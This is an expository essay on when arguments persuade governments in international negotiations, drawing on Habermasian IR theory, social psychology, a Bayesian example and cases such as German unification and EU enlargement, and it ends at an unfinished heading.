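# When Arguments Change What States Want: Conditions for Persuasion in International Negotiations, and Whether Frontier AI Risk Meets Them

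## What does it mean to persuade a state?

In the study of international relations, persuasion occurs when an argument changes a government's beliefs or preferences and the government was free to refuse. Scholars contrast it with more familiar ways of moving a government, such as threats, payments and shame. Many doubt that persuasion happens often, or at all, when the stakes are high. The classic statement of that doubt, according to Crawford's *Argument and Change in World Politics* (2002), is Otto von Bismarck's 1862 remark that iron and blood, not speeches and majority votes, settle the great questions of the age. Crawford also points out that governments that use brute force still make an effort to explain why it was necessary.

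A group of mostly German scholars debated what it means to persuade a state in the 1990s, and much of the vocabulary comes from their debate. The question matters again because governments are now discussing frontier AI risk, the danger that the most capable AI systems will cause large-scale harm through misuse or loss of human control. We can't judge whether argument could persuade a government on this or any other subject until we know what would count as persuasion.

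### Three logics of action

The central account in English of what it means to persuade a state is Thomas Risse's article *Let's Argue!* (2000; reprinted in *Domestic Politics and Norm Diffusion in International Relations*, 2017). It starts from a distinction that the organisation theorists James March and Johan Olsen had drawn between two ways of deciding what to do. Under the "logic of consequentialism", an actor has fixed preferences and picks the action it expects to have the best result, as when a government joins a fisheries treaty because its own catch will grow. Under the "logic of appropriateness", an actor works out what somebody in its position ought to do and does it, as when a government spares prisoners of war because civilised states do so.

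Risse says the logic of appropriateness combines two different kinds of behavior. People often follow a norm they have absorbed so thoroughly that they don't think about it. But when norms conflict, or it is unclear which one applies, people have to work out the right thing to do, and Risse says they do this by arguing. He therefore treats arguing as a third logic. The participants try to establish together whether their beliefs about cause and effect are correct, or which norm fits the situation, and they seek a consensus based on reasons. Their own interests are also open to challenge, so they may come away with different preferences, whereas bargainers keep the ones they started with.

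He draws the three logics as the corners of a triangle and expects real behaviour to fall somewhere inside it. Much of it falls between calculating and arguing, where people give reasons to convince others but don't intend to change their own minds. Frank Schimmelfennig, another of the German scholars, calls this rhetorical action. Risse remarks that if everyone does this, they can argue "until they are all blue in the face" and persuade nobody. Rhetoric succeeds only when at least one listener is open to a better argument.

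Theorists who model governments as calculators have a reasonable reply to this. Bernhard Zangl and Michael Zürn argued that a rational actor wants to correct its false beliefs, and so has every reason to listen. For example, a slave might convince his master that the master would be better off employing him for wages. Risse accepts this for disputes about facts, since people can learn that they had the facts wrong without questioning their preferences. He resists it for disputes about the rules of the game. If the master comes to think that owning people is wrong, his interests themselves have changed, and a model that takes interests as given cannot represent that. Both cases count as persuasion because an argument changed the master's policy, but the change goes deeper in the second.

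### What Habermas contributes

Risse takes his account of arguing from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. On Habermas's theory, anyone who makes a statement in earnest claims that it is true, that the norms behind it are right, and that the speaker is sincere. A listener can challenge each of these "validity claims". A delegate who says that states must ban a weapon because it kills mostly civilians is claiming that it does, that this is wrong enough to justify a ban, and that she means what she says. A listener can check the first claim against casualty figures and the second against accepted principles. Her sincerity is harder to examine. He can compare her words with her government's actions, but past a certain point, as Risse says, he has to trust her. Such trust is often lacking between governments.

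Habermas also holds that people can argue only if they share what he calls a common lifeworld, a stock of language, history, culture and accepted norms that both sides can appeal to. Critics, including Otto Keck, objected that diplomats from very different societies don't have one. Risse suggests that even anarchy, the absence of any government above states, gives them a minimal shared understanding, but he admits that a common belief that every state is out for itself does little to support reasonable conversation. His more convincing answer is that members of the European Union share much of this background and other states share less, but negotiators can build it up. East–West talks during the Cold War regularly included an exchange of memories of the Second World War, which looked like ritual, but Risse thinks it helped each side see the other as a trustworthy partner.

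In *Arguing and Bargaining in Multilateral Negotiations*, Ulbert, Risse and Müller (2004) studied talks on landmines, child labour, nuclear non-proliferation, climate change and other subjects. They found that negotiators made arguments and answered each other's in all phases. They conclude that diplomacy has substitutes for a lifeworld rooted in one culture, but add that constant arguing does not mean the arguments always affect the result.

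The most contested part of the theory is the "ideal speech situation", a conversation in which everyone concerned may take part on equal terms, nobody uses force or rank, and only the better argument counts. World politics looks nothing like this. Most states have no permanent seat on the UN Security Council, and Cameroon has to work much harder there than the United States to win support for the same view. Risse replies that Habermas meant the ideal as an assumption people have to make while they argue, and as a standard for recognising a sham, rather than as a description. When one side uses arms or wealth to force the other to agree, no one at the table believes they are still arguing.

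Michel Foucault's objection is more serious because it places power inside the conversation, in the rules about what a speaker can decently say. A government that wants a part in human rights diplomacy can deny a particular accusation, but it can hardly deny the norm without becoming a pariah. Risse accepts that such boundaries exist, but answers that people can argue about them too. He drops the demand for equal access, keeps the demand that rank should not decide what counts as a good argument, and recommends asking how far power explains the outcome. This makes the theory usable on real negotiations, but it also means that every case of apparent persuasion involves some power, which is always a possible rival explanation.

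### One demand, made in two ways

Risse's 2000 article described arguing partly by its motive, the search for truth. Four years later, Ulbert and colleagues instead defined it by the form of the talk, following a distinction by the political scientist Thomas Saretzki. They could not establish what the negotiators they studied privately wanted, and they found that it mattered less than they had supposed. Even a delegate with purely strategic aims has to respond to what others say, because repeating the same lines gets nowhere in a negotiation.

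Bargaining involves two parties. Each judges the other's moves by its own interests, and all it needs to know about the other is whether its threats and promises are credible. Arguing also involves an authority that both parties accept. The speaker appeals to this authority, and the listener can use it to judge the claim. It may be a treaty, a widely held norm or a body of scientific evidence. Sometimes it is an audience, as when two lawyers argue in front of a judge.

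Suppose that a small state wants a larger neighbour to accept a ban on anti-personnel landmines. Its delegate could put the demand like this:

> Sign the ban and we will renew the lease on your naval base. If you refuse, the lease ends in June.

To answer, the neighbour has to decide whether the base is worth more to it than the mines, and whether the threat is real. Nothing in the demand is about mines. The delegate could use the same words to ask for a fishing quota. Now the same demand as an argument:

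> We have both signed treaties that forbid attacks which cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. A buried mine cannot distinguish them, and it goes on killing after the war ends. A ban on mines follows from what we have both already accepted.

Here the treaties and any evidence about who steps on mines are the third party. The neighbour may still reply by mentioning the size of its army, but then it has moved from arguing to bargaining.

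Crawford calls arguments of this kind practical arguments because they end in a decision about what to do. They have a premise that names a goal (armies should spare civilians), a premise about cause and effect (mines kill civilians for years, however careful the army that laid them) and a conclusion (armies should give up mines). An opponent can attack any of these parts. He might say that sparing civilians is a fine goal but not worth the military disadvantage. He might dispute the cause and effect, because newer mines disarm themselves after some weeks. He might say that the premises support better maps of minefields but not a ban, or that no one could verify a ban. Or he might bring up a competing argument, that mines protect a thinly held border and so the civilians who live behind it. These replies all concern mines, war or law, and each gives the small state something it can answer.

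Delegates mix arguing and bargaining, often within one speech. Ulbert and colleagues treat the pure forms as the ends of a continuum, and found both rare. They also separate the act of arguing from its effect, a distinction that other writers blur. Kleine and Risse (2005), in *Arguing and Persuasion in the European Convention*, define "arguing and persuasion" together, as non-manipulative reason-giving meant to alter choices and preferences. Keeping the terms separate is safer, because a speaker can argue and fail completely, while persuasion requires that the argument change the listener's beliefs or preferences.

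### Goals, policy preferences, strategies and positions

Scholars disagree about whether states change their preferences partly because they use "preference" to mean different things, and this accounts for much of the dispute. The neighbour with the landmines has at least four things that could be called a preference.

| Term | Meaning | The neighbour and its mines |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the government ultimately wants | A secure border at a low cost in lives |
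| Policy preference | The policy it would choose, given its goals and present beliefs | Keep the mines |
| Strategy | How it sets about getting that policy | Slow the talks down, seek an exemption for borders |
| Position | What its delegation says it wants | "We favour a ban once the technical questions are settled" |

A state can change its position or its strategy without changing what it wants. If it signs a ban on mines in order to keep its naval base, its position has changed, but it would still rather have the mines. A change of policy preference does change what a state wants, and new beliefs are enough to produce one. A general staff that learns from a good study that mines delay an attacker by only an hour may come to favour the ban, though it wants a secure border just as much as before. Risse (2004) describes this kind of change in *Global Governance and Communicative Action*,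 calling arguing a learning mechanism through which governments reassess their interests in the light of new facts and new moral knowledge. Ulbert and colleagues call an effect on knowledge and information the weak version of persuasion, and an effect on fundamental interests and preferences the strong version.

Risse uses German unification to show preferences changing. Early in 1990 the American and West German governments wanted a united Germany inside NATO, while the Soviet leadership, once it accepted unification, wanted the new Germany to be neutral. In February James Baker, the American secretary of state, asked Mikhail Gorbachev whether he would rather see an independent Germany outside NATO with no American troops or a Germany tied into the alliance. Gorbachev did not commit himself, but he said he could see advantages in having the troops there and did not want "a replay of Versailles",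 after which Germany had been able to rearm. At a summit at the end of May, President George H. W. Bush tried a different argument. He suggested that the principles of the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, which Gorbachev believed in, gave Germany the right to choose its own alliance, and Gorbachev immediately agreed.

Risse concludes that the Soviet leaders changed their preferences over both outcomes and policies, while the Americans changed neither. Helmut Kohl, the West German chancellor, changed only his preferences over policies, such as the speed and form of unification.

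In the table's terms, Gorbachev's change looks more modest than that. Baker challenged the belief that a neutral Germany would serve Soviet security, not the goal of security itself. Risse himself says that a Germany anchored in NATO was in the Soviet Union's "enlightened" self-interest, even if most of the leadership could not see it until 1990. Bush appealed to a norm, but one Gorbachev already held. Neither argument required Gorbachev to adopt a new goal. Someone who counts Germany's alliance as the outcome will say that his preference over outcomes changed, while someone who counts Soviet security as the outcome will say that he changed his mind about the means, even if they agree on everything that happened in the talks.

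They might well disagree about why it happened. The Soviet economy was in crisis and increasingly dependent on Western credit, which might explain the outcome without persuasion. Risse answers that Moscow still had choices, such as keeping its 300,000 troops in East Germany, and that Western governments took that possibility seriously. The record of the decisive moment is also thin. It comes mainly from a history by Philip Zelikow and Condoleezza Rice, who had both served on Bush's staff. In Gorbachev's own account, it was Bush who gave way, by agreeing that Germany could leave NATO if it wished. Persuasion is a plausible explanation of the episode, but not the only one.

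### Whose mind has to change

Gorbachev stunned his delegation by agreeing with Bush. Some of his advisers began to quarrel with each other in front of the Americans, and Zelikow and Rice recall that the others seemed almost to physically distance themselves from what he had said. If this was persuasion, Bush had persuaded only Gorbachev, who was in a position to commit the Soviet Union.

Goodman and Jinks (2005) write in *International Law and State Socialization* that persuasion and coercion act on relevant individuals, not on states as such, and that a state's behavior reflects the effects on those individuals. Which individuals are relevant varies. A delegate at a conference normally works from instructions, so if a foreign colleague convinces her, her state's position does not change until she convinces someone in her capital.

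Persuading a state often means persuading a ministry, and ministries disagree. Goodman and Jinks discuss Britain's response to the Genocide Convention of 1948, a case the legal historian Brian Simpson had reconstructed from the British archives. The Foreign Office came to favour joining, but the Home Office worried about Britain's extradition agreements and its freedom to grant political asylum. In 1955 a Foreign Office official complained of "solid obstruction of the kind that only the Home Office can produce", although his own department had rejected the obvious compromise of joining with a reservation on asylum. Britain finally joined in 1970. For most of the years in between, it makes little sense to ask what "Britain" thought of the treaty, because the two departments held different views and neither could overrule the other.

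Persuading a state therefore means changing the minds of enough of the people whose consent the policy needs, or of people who can override the rest. Risse calls this two-level arguing, since negotiators have to convince their foreign counterparts and then their own government or public. Müller (2017), in *Grenzen der Logiken und Logik der Grenzen*, describes the domestic half as openly settling what an international norm means at home and how it fits the norms a country already has.

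### Coercion and acculturation

A government can also change its conduct without being convinced of anything. In *How to Influence States*, Goodman and Jinks (2004) distinguish three ways that states and institutions influence other states: coercion, persuasion and acculturation. They use "coercion" to mean both material rewards and punishments, so a bribe counts as coercion, as does a blockade. That is an odd use of the word, and they call it "material inducement" instead in a later book, *Socializing States*.

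A government acculturates when it adopts the beliefs and practices of the states around it because it is uncomfortable being the odd one out, without weighing whether they are right or what it would materially gain or lose. British papers on the Genocide Convention show this discomfort repeatedly. An internal memorandum of 1948 called the government's sceptical position "dangerously near unsupportable", at a time when no other state was so dismissive of the treaty. That December the attorney general, Hartley Shawcross, warned the foreign secretary that failing to vote for the text would leave Britain in a minority with the Slav states and South Africa. Britain voted in favour. Nobody had threatened or paid it to do so, and it had always accepted that genocide was a crime. Goodman and Jinks read the decision as one about Britain's place in the world, and mostly it was. But in the same telegram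 Shawcross also said he would find the criticism justified, which sounds like a judgement on the merits. Persuasion and acculturation are distinct in theory, but they can occur together.

The international lawyer Harold Koh suggested that acculturation, in which governments copy their peers, is incomplete persuasion. Goodman and Jinks reply that the term refers to a process, whatever its outcome. Governments that copy their peers often conform in public while carrying on as before in private, which is good evidence that nobody convinced them. But a government may also come to believe fully in a practice it copied. So sincere belief, even when it can be established, does not prove that an argument produced it. Outward compliance is even weaker evidence of persuasion, since governments also comply because of rhetorical entrapment, when others publicly hold them to their earlier statements.

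The two camps also define persuasion somewhat differently. Kleine and Risse insist that it be non-manipulative, while Goodman and Jinks say that it involves the strategic manipulation of frames, meaning the terms in which people discuss an issue, such as security or humanitarian duty. The 1990 summit shows how hard it is to decide whether an argument is manipulative. Bush deliberately redescribed a question about security as one about self-determination, and there is little sign that he was open to changing his own view. Risse classes what the Americans did as rhetorical action but still counts the episode as persuasion, because Gorbachev was listening and, on Risse's reading of the situation in Moscow, could have said no.

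## When is argument said to change what a state wants?

Even if Bush did persuade Gorbachev in 1990, a diplomat can't learn from one summit when to expect the same result again. That takes knowledge of scope conditions, the circumstances a cause requires to work. In the early 2000s, scholars drew up several lists of these conditions for persuasion. The lists overlap a good deal because the scholars read one another and borrowed from the same psychologists. But the scholars disagree on points that matter in practice, such as who makes the best speaker and whether the public should be listening.

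### The conditions

Jeffrey Checkel (2001), in *Why Comply?*, set out to explain why governments obey international norms. His fellow constructivists, who hold that ideas and norms shape what states want, often answered that governments learn. He thought they had not shown how. In Martha Finnemore's work, for instance, officials of the UN agency UNESCO "teach" national civil servants, whose values then change, and he objects that she documents no exchange between the two. Something just happens "between the earlobes". To fill the gap he turned to social psychology and research on communication, and derived five hypotheses. Argument is more likely to persuade, he proposes, when:

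1. the listener is in a new and uncertain situation, because the issue is new or because of a crisis or a serious policy failure, and so has a motive to analyse new information;
2. the listener has few ingrained beliefs that contradict the message, as novices usually do;
3. the speaker is an authoritative member of a group to which the listener belongs or wants to belong;
4. the speaker does not lecture or demand, but "acts out principles of serious deliberative argument";
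5. the two of them meet in a private, insulated and less politicised setting.

These are all claims about likelihood. Checkel does not say that persuasion needs all five, or how much each one counts, and he calls them preliminary. In *"Going Native" in Europe?*, a working paper on the Council of Europe (an intergovernmental human rights organisation), Checkel (2001) concedes that several cannot be falsified as they stand. It is unclear how to measure an insulated setting or a serious argument, so a researcher who already knows how the talks ended can easily decide that the setting was insulated if somebody changed his mind and politicised if nobody did.

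In *Socialization in International Institutions*, Alastair Iain Johnston (2003) studied the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue among Asian and Pacific governments. His conditions for persuading an individual are close to Checkel's, but he also names five features of an institution that would bring those conditions about.

A small membership lets delegates get to know and like each other, and people accept more from those they like. It also helps if the group recognises a couple of members as authorities on the subject, because the others are then more likely to accept what they say. When decisions need consensus, delegates have to talk through their objections because they can't outvote anyone. A body that exists to deliberate, and not to negotiate or make law, has no obvious benefits to share out, so its members feel less pressure to represent their governments. Delegates can also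 follow an argument further when their governments leave them alone, either because the issue is narrow and technical or because nobody at home cares much about it.

The autonomy Johnston describes makes it easier to change a delegate's mind, but perhaps no easier to change a state's policy. A delegate whose capital isn't paying attention still has to convince her colleagues there, who did not hear the arguments and may start paying attention as soon as she asks them to do something.

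Ulbert and colleagues list eight hypotheses, more than any of the others. Like the others, they expect uncertainty and a credible speaker to make persuasion easier. They also consider the rules that already govern an issue, the political systems of the states involved, and "resonance", meaning that an argument fits what the listener already accepts. They distinguish regulatory problems, where governments write common rules to deal with a shared difficulty, from distributive ones, where they divide up costs or benefits.

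| What should help | Checkel | Johnston | Ulbert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | New and uncertain, through novelty, crisis or policy failure | Very new or potentially threatening | Governments unsure about the problem and about their own interests |
| Listener | A novice with few contrary beliefs | Few ingrained contrary attitudes; a free hand from the capital | Unsure what to want (the same hypothesis as above) |
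| Speaker | An authoritative member of the listener's group | The same, in a small and close-knit group | A neutral third party, or someone with a legitimate claim to moral authority or knowledge |
| Argument | Offered without lecturing or demanding | – | Resonates with the listener's attitudes or experience, or with norms already accepted |
| Setting | Private, insulated, less politicised | Few members, some with recognised authority | Closed meetings if preferences are few and fixed; open debate if democracies are speaking and seek the consent of democratic audiences |
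| Rules | – | Decisions by consensus | A dense set of agreed norms, rules and procedures |
| Task | – | To deliberate | To solve a regulatory problem, not a distributive one |
| States | – | – | Democracies on both sides, who should argue more and bargain less |

The rows don't show some conflicts between the studies. Checkel and Johnston say the speaker should be an insider, while Ulbert and colleagues say it should be someone with no stake in the dispute, such as a mediator or a body of experts. Both could be right for different audiences, but a government choosing an envoy would get opposite advice. "Small" is also imprecise. Johnston counts the Forum, with 22 member states, as relatively small. The Council of Europe committee that Checkel studied had 25 to 35 people in the room when it met in full, but much of its substantive debate took place in a working party of eight to ten. Checkel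 reports in *Persuasion in International Institutions* that members tried to persuade each other mainly in this working party.

Checkel mentions in passing that these conditions can also produce groupthink, in which people talk each other into a bad decision. A small, insulated group that defers to its most respected member is especially prone to it. The conditions therefore help predict when people are likely to change their minds, but not whether their new views will be closer to the truth.

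### What the psychologists found

The conditions come from different sources. Ulbert and colleagues took the idea about dense rules from Habermas, because existing treaties can supply the shared background that he thought arguing requires. Their hypotheses about democracies draw on research into why democracies rarely fight each other, and the one about regulatory problems comes from rationalist theories of international regimes. Resonance comes from constructivist studies of norms. Checkel supports the preference for privacy by citing the political theorist Jon Elster, among others, but Ulbert and colleagues cite Elster for the "civilizing effect" of arguing in public.

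The claims about uncertainty, novices and credible speakers come mostly from psychology. Ulbert and colleagues rely partly on a review that Shelly Chaiken wrote with two colleagues, and her earlier paper, *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (1980), is an example of this kind of evidence. In the first of its two experiments, Chaiken gave students at the University of Massachusetts a transcript of an interview with a university administrator. The administrator called undergraduates responsible and mature in one version, and irresponsible and immature in the other. He then gave either six arguments or two, either for sleeping much less than eight hours a night or for switching the university to trimesters. Some students expected to discuss the same topic at a later session, and the rest expected to discuss a different one.

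The students who expected to discuss the topic changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, whether or not the administrator was likeable. The others moved further towards his view when he was likeable, and the number of arguments had no effect on them. In Chaiken's second experiment, people with little interest in the issue moved more after one argument from a likeable speaker than after five from an unlikeable one, while people who cared about it moved slightly more after the five. She argues that people make the effort to weigh arguments when it matters to them to be right. Otherwise they fall back on rules of thumb, for example that experts are usually correct or that people tend to agree with those they like.

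Meeting more of the conditions for persuasion does not necessarily make it more likely. Novelty and uncertainty should help because they make the listener think hard about new information, but a respected or well-liked speaker sways people most when they are not thinking hard. The envoy's standing should therefore matter less when a new issue makes a minister think hard, and a minister who decides based on that standing probably wasn't weighing the arguments.

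Johnston recognises two processes here, which psychologists call the central and peripheral routes to persuasion. He suggests that they can work together, because people are more willing to think hard, and favourably, about a proposal from someone they like. That seems plausible for old colleagues on a committee, but it explains less about novices, who Johnston says find authority especially convincing because they have little information of their own. An inexperienced official may therefore change her mind easily because she takes the word of the expert in the room.

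Whether an official who agrees out of admiration for the speaker has been persuaded depends on what one wants from the theory. If persuasion means that an argument changed the listener's mind, this is at best a borderline case. That does not trouble Checkel, who writes that researchers in the field often find that the appeal of the speaker and the openness of the listener change minds, rather than the force of the better argument. It would be a problem for Risse, who took from Habermas the hope that rank would not decide what counts as a good argument. The distinction may also affect how long agreement lasts. When Chaiken's assistants telephoned the students about ten days later, the results supported her prediction that opinions based on the arguments would last longer than opinions based on the speaker. A government that agreed because it admired an envoy might likewise return to its earlier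 position after the envoy left, though nobody has tested this on governments.

Novelty alone may not prompt careful thought. Chaiken varied how much the topic mattered to her readers, not how new it was. A ministry that thinks a new issue unimportant may well rely on who is speaking rather than on the arguments. She also varied the number of arguments rather than their quality, although she cites an experiment by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo in which the strength of the arguments mattered more to people who were involved in the issue.

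A student thinking about trimesters is also in a different position from a delegate with instructions from her capital. Kock, Jørgensen and Rørbech (1998), on whom Checkel drew for his point about not lecturing, warn that experiments that isolate one variable transfer poorly to real politics, where countless variables act at once. They recommend observing persuasion in authentic settings with some built-in controls. Checkel grants that many people consider the experimental literature full of conflicting results. He took hypotheses from it and tested them by process tracing, which reconstructs a decision step by step from documents and interviews.

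### Is it just updating?

A sceptic might accept most of the conditions but say that explaining them doesn't require a theory of persuasion. Anyone who forms beliefs sensibly will respond more to evidence when she starts with an open mind and trusts the source. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, makes this precise. It multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

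Suppose a defence official hears a claim that landmines barely slow an attacker. She is new to the subject and gives the claim a probability of 0.2, or odds of one to four. A foreign delegate then shows her a military study that supports it. She estimates that such a study would appear 40 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 10 per cent of the time if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is four.

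> 0.2 / 0.8 × 4 = 1, so her belief rises to 0.5

Her older colleague, who has planned border defences for thirty years, gives the claim a probability of 0.01. He reads the same study and judges it the same way.

> 0.01 / 0.99 × 4 ≈ 0.04, so his belief rises to about 0.04

He is as rational as she is, but he would need four independent studies of this strength to get past 0.5. Three would leave him at 0.39.

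Suppose instead that the study comes from a campaigner who would produce something like it whatever the truth was, say 99 per cent of the time if mines are useless and 90 per cent if they are not. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.1, and the new official's probability that mines are useless rises only from 0.2 to 0.22. The campaigner may be right, but his study is weak evidence because she would have expected it from him either way.

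So a few lines of arithmetic reproduce the advantage of novices and much of the advantage of credible speakers. Checkel anticipated this objection. He grants that a rationalist could find his first two conditions sufficient to explain learning, but replies that such an account leaves out the interaction. For the Bayesian, he writes, learning takes place largely regardless of what others in the room say or do. In his own account, uncertainty and inexperience only make a listener easier to convince. She is convinced in an exchange with a speaker she respects, who argues seriously and in private. He adds that actors in such models use new information to revise their strategies but not their preferences, while he wants to explain how preferences change.

 

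A Bayesian does care who is speaking, as the campaigner's case shows, so Checkel overstates the contrast. But the formula does not explain where the 40 and the 10 per cent come from. The official may object that the study tested old mines, and the delegate may answer that newer ones did no better. A Bayesian can treat that answer as more evidence, but she would not have received it without the conversation. The formula can also explain why the official changes her policy but not why she would change her goals, which is the limit Risse saw in the case of the slave's master. Checkel's reply is therefore strongest where a government's goals change, and those cases are also the hardest to document.

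Some evidence from outside diplomacy suggests that the exchange itself matters. Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, studied a nationally representative event at which citizens discussed politics in small groups. He recorded who said what, how well they justified it and to whom they addressed it. Well-justified arguments between peers who engaged each other directly consistently predicted changes of opinion. Gains in knowledge did not drive most of the change. This fits Checkel's view, though a Bayesian could answer that people who reply to each other directly also give each other more relevant evidence. The finding also may not apply to diplomats, who, unlike these citizens, have instructions to follow and governments to report to.

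### A test on seven negotiations

The project behind Ulbert and colleagues' eight hypotheses was the most systematic early attempt to test the conditions on diplomats. They chose multilateral negotiations as hard cases because delegates go there to get something for their governments, not to deliberate. If argument matters even there, it probably matters elsewhere. They picked seven negotiations to vary two of the conditions, the density of existing rules and the type of problem. The UN climate talks appear twice because they began with few agreed rules and later had many.

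| | Dense existing rules | Few existing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly regulatory | Review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty; International Labour Organization convention on child labour | Treaty banning landmines; International Criminal Court |
| Mainly distributive | EU talks on limits for greenhouse gases; later UN climate talks | UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD); early UN climate talks |

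For each case, the researchers compared what the same delegation said at successive stages and looked for changes in its aims and reasons. They also asked how the talks would have gone without arguing. They had written protocols for only four of the negotiations and could sit in on two, and many of the diplomats they interviewed had trouble remembering who had argued what. They dropped the EU case for lack of data. The project lost its funding after the first period, so some of the other case studies were less complete than planned.

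Ulbert and colleagues report that the hypothesis about the density of rules generally held up. Where governments had already agreed on norms and procedures, negotiators routinely appealed to them, and anyone who challenged them ran into difficulty. At a review conference of the non-proliferation treaty, a diplomat from a nuclear-weapons state lost his case when he seemed to question the treaty's duty to disarm. They add that rules had little effect by themselves, and somebody had to "activate" them by showing that they applied to the problem at hand. In the climate and landmine talks, where no specific standard existed, negotiators drew analogies with similar cases. The talks on the criminal court had no real precedent, so negotiators first had to redescribe the issue to make an analogy possible.

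The confirmation is weaker than it sounds. The story about the nuclear diplomat shows that he could not decently say what he wanted to, not that he changed his mind. Ulbert and colleagues are most confident that argument changed the preferences of important governments on child labour, landmines and the criminal court, but two of those three cases began with few rules. They explain that a skilled advocate or a trusted source of knowledge can substitute for dense rules. That may be so, but it would make dense rules one of several aids to persuasion rather than a requirement. The climate talks might have offered a cleaner comparison, since the issue stayed the same while the rules multiplied, but Ulbert and colleagues do not compare the earlier and later phases. They do report that disagreement about fairness continued to block the talks for years.

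They reject outright the hypothesis that arguing works better on regulatory problems. Bargaining does dominate when governments finally decide who gets what, they say, but every negotiation has a phase like that, including those about rules. Governments must first agree on what a fair division would be, and bargaining cannot settle that, because a compromise between rival ideas of fairness collapses as soon as someone has to give something up. Negotiators also argue about how to describe an issue, and the description they settle on helps determine whether it looks like a matter of setting common rules or of dividing shares.

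This makes a good case that distributive talks need argument, but it does not show that argument succeeds in them as often as in regulatory talks. All three negotiations in which the authors are confident that preferences changed were mainly regulatory. In the climate talks, their chief distributive example, the argument about fairness went unresolved. Negotiators there who pointed to the earlier agreements on the ozone layer quickly won support for starting with a general framework convention, but that was a decision about procedure. The authors also count the EU talks as evidence against the hypothesis, although they had dropped that case, and they report no findings on this point from UNCTAD. Their evidence does not settle whether governments are harder to persuade when there are costs to divide, as has long been suspected.

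On the other hypotheses, Ulbert and colleagues found strong support for credible speakers and for resonance, mixed results on privacy, no clear answer on democracies, and no sign that uncertainty was either necessary or sufficient. *Deliberately Changing the Discourse* (Risse and Ulbert 2005), a later article from the same project, accordingly emphasizes the speaker and how the speaker frames the issue. None of the eight conditions reliably produced persuasion, and Ulbert and colleagues say that they could hardly reach firm conclusions about when arguing works. With six usable cases and eight hypotheses, they could not have separated the conditions' effects even with perfect records.

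## How can persuasion be told apart from pressure?

To work out when argument persuades governments, researchers first have to know which governments it persuaded. A government that comes to support a ban on landmines may believe the case for it. It may also have received something in return, feared looking callous, or appointed a new minister who already favoured the ban. Its delegate will give much the same speech in every case, because few governments admit that they changed position because of a reward or public shaming.

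Schimmelfennig (2001), in *The Community Trap*, concludes that arguments led the European Union to admit the formerly communist countries of Central and Eastern Europe without changing the opponents' minds. The decision looks like persuasion because the applicants had little to offer except arguments, and most of the members were reluctant but gave way.

### Who wanted enlargement

When the new democracies asked to join the European Community in the early 1990s, only three of its twelve members, Britain, Denmark and Germany, wanted an early and firm commitment to admit them. Schimmelfennig calls these three the "drivers" and the other nine the "brakemen".

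Self-interest explains most of this line-up. Germany produced 27 per cent of the EU's output but supplied 41 per cent of the EU's exports to the region. Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland gained most from the common budget, about 80 per cent of which went to farming and poorer regions. The applicants were poor and had farmland equal to 44 per cent of the EU's, so they would compete for the same money. France had reason to fear that the applicants would side with Germany. Britain's Conservative government, which disliked European integration, seems to have hoped that enlargement would loosen the Community.

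The applicants couldn't force the EU to admit them. Most of them did between 40 and 65 per cent of their trade with the EU, while the region accounted for at most about 5 per cent of the EU's external trade. Germany and Britain were powerful, but they had too much at stake in the Community to threaten to form a separate club with the applicants. As a theory of bargaining would predict, the members first offered association agreements, which freed trade in industrial goods but made exceptions for farm produce, textiles, coal, iron and steel, where the applicants were competitive. The agreements described membership as the applicants' objective, not the Community's.

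But in June 1993 the heads of government agreed in Copenhagen that the associated countries "shall become members", and in March 1998 the EU opened detailed negotiations with five of them. No change in the members' interests or bargaining power explains this.

### Held to their own words

Schimmelfennig's explanation starts with decades of speeches. The treaty that founded the European Economic Community gave "any European state" the right to apply. During the Cold War, Western leaders could praise the unity of the whole continent without having to admit the countries of the Soviet bloc, which were in no position to apply. François Mitterrand, soon to be president of France, said in 1980 that the existing Community was a second-best option. In December 1989, just after the Berlin Wall fell, the heads of government declared that they still aimed at "overcoming the divisions of Europe".

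The new governments treated these statements as a promise. Hungary's foreign minister described his country's application as a return to a community "to which it has always belonged". Others pointed out that the Community had admitted Spain and Portugal for political reasons, despite economic problems. Their allies inside the Community made the same case. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, said that members could not call these countries part of Europe and then tell them the club was too exclusive for them. Jacques Delors, the president of the European Commission, mocked governments that made fine speeches "with a sob in your voice on Sunday" and opposed trade concessions on Monday.

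The brakemen had few good replies. They could not reject the principle of a Europe open to all its democracies, because their own membership rested on it. They could question the other side's motives, but that worked only against Britain, not against Germany or Václav Havel, the former dissident who was now president of Czechoslovakia. They could say that the applicants weren't ready, which was true, but nobody was proposing to admit them at once, and an unready country can still be promised eventual membership. Their best reply was that the members should integrate more deeply before taking in others. Germany and the Commission answered that they wanted to do both.

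So the brakemen made small concessions, and each one made the next harder to refuse. Mitterrand's adviser Hubert Védrine wrote in his memoirs that Mitterrand felt resisting put him in a morally awkward position. In 1991 France signed treaties with Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia that supported their hopes of joining, and the Hungarian prime minister promptly announced that he trusted the French president's word. The Commission exceeded its instructions by adding a line to the draft association agreements saying that the agreements would help the applicants towards membership, and no government formally objected. In 1992 the Commission wrote a report that treated enlargement almost as settled policy, and the governments barely discussed it.

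This is rhetorical entrapment. Schimmelfennig writes that shaming of this kind "does not equal persuasion", because it silences opponents without convincing them. His best evidence is that the brakemen kept fighting wherever the principle did not bind them. Alan Mayhew, who observed several summits, noticed that leaders hardly disputed the goal of accession but had great difficulty agreeing on minor trade concessions to the applicants. Governments that had come to believe in enlargement would probably have been more generous.

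Schimmelfennig admits that he has no direct evidence of how the arguments affected anyone's thinking. He relies largely on what the opponents did not say, and silence is hard to interpret. A government may keep quiet because it is trapped, because it now agrees, or because a promise that falls due in ten years requires nothing of it today. He accepts that the distant date made consent easier.

He also allows that some members sincerely believed in a united Europe and changed course because they were ashamed of having neglected it. That is very close to persuasion, because if a French official wants a united Europe and realises while listening to Havel that French policy stands in the way of one, an argument has changed his policy preference. Risse counts Bush's similar appeal to Gorbachev in 1990 as persuasion. It matters a great deal whether French officials were ashamed of their policy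 or only embarrassed by it, but we can't tell from their public statements.

### Leaving an opponent without a reply

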